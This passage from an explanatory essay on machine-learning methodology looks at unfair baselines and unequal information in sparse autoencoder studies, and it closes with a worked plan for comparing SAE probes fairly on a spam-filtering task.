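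In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) counted unfair comparisons in another field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional solvers do. They set two rules for a fair comparison: the methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional solver must be efficient for that problem. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines. The conventional solver did better in seven, and in one case a claimed 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown.

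Such a count requires reviewers to agree on what a strong baseline is. In *NIPS* (2018), a systematic review of machine-learning papers, reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had included a baseline representative of the state of the art. SAE studies would raise the same problem, because a reviewer in 2024 might have accepted a last-token probe as strong and then changed their mind after Kantamneni and colleagues tested attention-pooled probes.

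Readers can tell from a paper that a baseline is missing or that one method had more settings, but not what a better baseline would have scored. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, measured this for 36 prediction tasks from papers in the Nature, Science and Cell families of journals. They had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline script for each task that ran within 30 minutes, without pretrained weights or graphics processors. The baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor, and matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. The published method stayed ahead on the other 24, so a weak baseline doesn't by itself make a claim false.

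Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks, so not all of these baselines were simple. The model could also read the published score for most tasks, though not the test labels.

Surveys also miss unpublished work. Of the 82 articles in McGreivy and Hakim's review, 76 claimed a win for machine learning and four reported a loss, which suggests that many losses went unreported.

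### A repair method that knows the answer

The clearest case of unequal information comes from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model answers a question using documents that a search system has found. Some of these documents are *distractors*, which are on the right topic but lead the model to a wrong answer. *The Mechanics of Interference* (Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues, 2026) presents LatDefuse, which edits SAE latents to undo this effect. It restored the right answer in up to 94% of cases.

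The researchers tested only questions on which distractors had misled the model, about 255 per model, with the correct document placed between two distractors. For each question, LatDefuse finds the point where the wrong answer diverges from the right one and adjusts the latents until the model favours the correct token, which the method has to be given. The rival methods were instead given information about which document was correct and which were distractors.

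*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes RAGLens, a detector that has to flag unsupported answers itself. Correcting the errors as well would be harder. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and distractors cause 100 errors. LatDefuse, given the right answers, might repair 94 of the 100. A method without those answers might flag 70 of the errors and 90 of the 900 correct answers. It might then repair 35 of the errors and spoil 9 of the correct answers, which would raise accuracy from 90% to 92.6%.

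LatDefuse requires the correct answer in advance, and anyone who has that answer could score 100% without the method, so comparing 94% with 35% doesn't show which method is better. The 94% is evidence about the model, because it shows that a sparse edit can usually restore the answer. To find out whether the SAE matters, researchers could optimise an edit of the raw activation towards the same token, with the same limit on its size.

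Other retrieval studies differ in similar ways. In one that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, the latents were chosen from 2,000 rewritten search queries that had already improved the results. The steering would need to be tested on queries not selected for success.

Lamsiyah and colleagues call unequal information a hypothesis for why studies disagree until someone varies each condition separately. Several conditions changed at once between the studies, as they did in the conflict between Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues over classification.

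### Grades of evidence

They also grade the evidence for different kinds of claim. Each grade applies to a claim in a particular setting, so one paper can have strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latents predict a label | A correlation in the training data | Performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Tests on new kinds of data and of calibration; equal labels; checks for confounding and leaked test data |
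| The latents control behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities | Matched baselines for choosing latents and for control; tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

*Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if a spam filter is calibrated, 80% of the emails it rates 80% likely to be spam are spam. Kantamneni and colleagues meet much of the higher standard for prediction, since they gave both sides the same labels and tested on shifted data. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't measure calibration.

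Neither row covers compute or tuning budgets, so a study could earn the highest grade for prediction after trying ten times as many settings for its own method as for the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues do ask for equal tuning in the experiment they propose.

### Crossing dictionaries, selection rules and controllers

An SAE method for changing behaviour has at least three parts: a dictionary, a rule for selecting latents, and a *controller*, which decides when to edit. Papers usually change several of these together. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing every combination of dictionary, selection rule and controller on the same data splits. They also include baselines that work directly on the activations, with the same labels and tuning budgets.

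| What changes | What a difference in scores would show |
|---|---|
| The dictionary | Whether one set of latents is better than another |
| Selecting latents with or without labels | How much the labels help in finding the right latents |
| Editing every input, or only those a gate flags | How much of the gain comes from knowing when to act |
| Latents, or a raw probe or difference-in-means vector | Whether the task needs an SAE at all |

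An invented example shows what crossing adds. One group reports a steering score of 0.60 for dictionary A, with latents selected using labels. Another reports 0.43 for dictionary B, with latents selected by their descriptions. Readers might conclude that A is much better. Running the two missing combinations gives:

| | Selected with labels | Selected by description |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0.60 | 0.44 |
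| Dictionary B | 0.58 | 0.43 |

On average, changing the dictionary accounts for 0.015 of the 0.17 gap, less than a tenth, and changing the selection rule accounts for the remaining 0.155.

Some recent studies have varied one part at a time. *D-Scope* (2026), which steers image generators, held the dictionary fixed and found that one rule for retrieving latents consistently outperformed another. The dictionary's training mattered most when that training left few latents to choose from. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) repeated an analysis with a second dictionary at the same place in the model and traced one low result to the selection rule rather than the dictionary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that latents whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. A ranking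 can therefore leave out useful latents, which is a reason to test more than one rule.

The strength of the edit also needs matching. Doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving its activation value leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

$$c_k f_k = \frac{c_k}{2}\,(2 f_k)$$

Adding 5 to a latent's value can change the activations by different amounts in two dictionaries. Researchers can instead make the activation changes equal in size, but they have to decide whether to match them at every token or over the whole text. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports that such choices can change the comparison.

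Another trap is replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which also removes everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding only the change in the latents to the original activation avoids this:

$$x' = x + \sum_k (c'_k - c_k)\, f_k$$

Even the full crossed experiment can't show why one dictionary is better. Two public dictionaries may differ in design, size, sparsity and training text, and separating those causes requires training new dictionaries.

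### A comparison plan for the spam filter

Classification needs no controller, so the design is simpler. The plan below applies it to the company with 2,000 labelled emails. The numbers are suggestions.

Every method gets the same 1,200 labeled emails for training and 400 for choosing settings. The other 400 are too few for a reliable test, so the company labels 3,600 more and tests on all 4,000. Every method that accepts instructions also gets the company's written definition of spam.

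Each of the four SAE probes and four competing methods gets 60 settings, so each side has 240 chances to find a good setting.

| Method | The 60 settings |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 5 layers × 2 ways of pooling × 6 penalties |
| Attention-pooled probe on raw activations | 5 layers × 12 training settings |
| Prompted language model | 60 prompts, with different wordings and examples |
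| Small fine-tuned language model | 60 random training settings |
| SAE probe, for each of 2 dictionaries and 2 selection rules | 5 layers × 2 ways of pooling × 3 numbers of latents × 2 penalties |

One selection rule picks the latents that differ most between spam and legitimate mail in the training set. The other has a language model pick latents by comparing their descriptions with the company's definition. Both then use the training labels to fit the classifier.

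To check that the task isn't too easy, the researchers also run two controls that aren't part of the comparison: logistic regression on word counts and an SAE with a random, frozen encoder.

The researchers choose the best SAE probe and the best rival by AUROC on the 400 selection emails. They repeat the procedure, including the search, for ten random divisions of the 1,600 emails and ten random starts. They look at the 4,000 test emails only after all the choices are final, and they report all ten results and their average.

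The report lists the compute used for the search, the compute per email, the staff hours and the price of the labels. It gives the SAE's cost with and without a share of the dictionary's fixed cost.

**What counts as a loss.** Before the test, the company decides that a gain of less than 0.01 in AUROC is not worth the extra work. Let $\Delta$ be the SAE probe's average lead over the best rival. The SAE probe wins if the whole 95% interval for $\Delta$ lies above 0.01, and loses if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes 0.01, the result is undecided and the company needs more test emails. A tie therefore counts as a loss, because equal performance doesn't justify adding the SAE's extra parts.

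A larger test set lets this rule settle more comparisons. Suppose both methods score about 0.94, half the emails are spam, and the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.7. With 4,000 test emails, the interval extends about 0.006 on either side of $\Delta$, so a lead of 0.02 is a win and a lead of 0.003 is a loss. With the original 400 emails, it extends about 0.019, so the original lead of 0.02 is undecided even before counting the variation between training runs.

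Researchers on one SAE project wrote down such rules before running their controls. They would keep their paper's title, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), if the SAE was significantly ahead of a random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 tests. If the random dictionary came within noise of the SAE on at least 8, they would credit the result to giving rare features more weight. The SAE was ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons. The researchers had added these controls after seeing their main results, and neither rule would have covered an outcome of ten clear wins and six near-ties.

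### When an SAE is worth its cost

Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with the simpler method. For a label that someone can already name, they recommend a well-tuned supervised probe with the same number of labels. To control outputs, they suggest trying directions taken straight from the activations before turning to a dictionary, which also requires selecting latents. To test an idea about how one part of a model works, it may be enough to study neurons or attention heads (which move information between tokens).

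They find an SAE more compelling when researchers can reuse its latents across many questions, when they want to discover something they can't yet name, or when tests have shown it to be more precise or more efficient. The advice fits the evidence on probing, but it leaves out prompting and fine-tuning, which did best at steering in AxBench. SAEs used for discovery should also be compared with another method, such as the language-model method that Kempf and colleagues tested.
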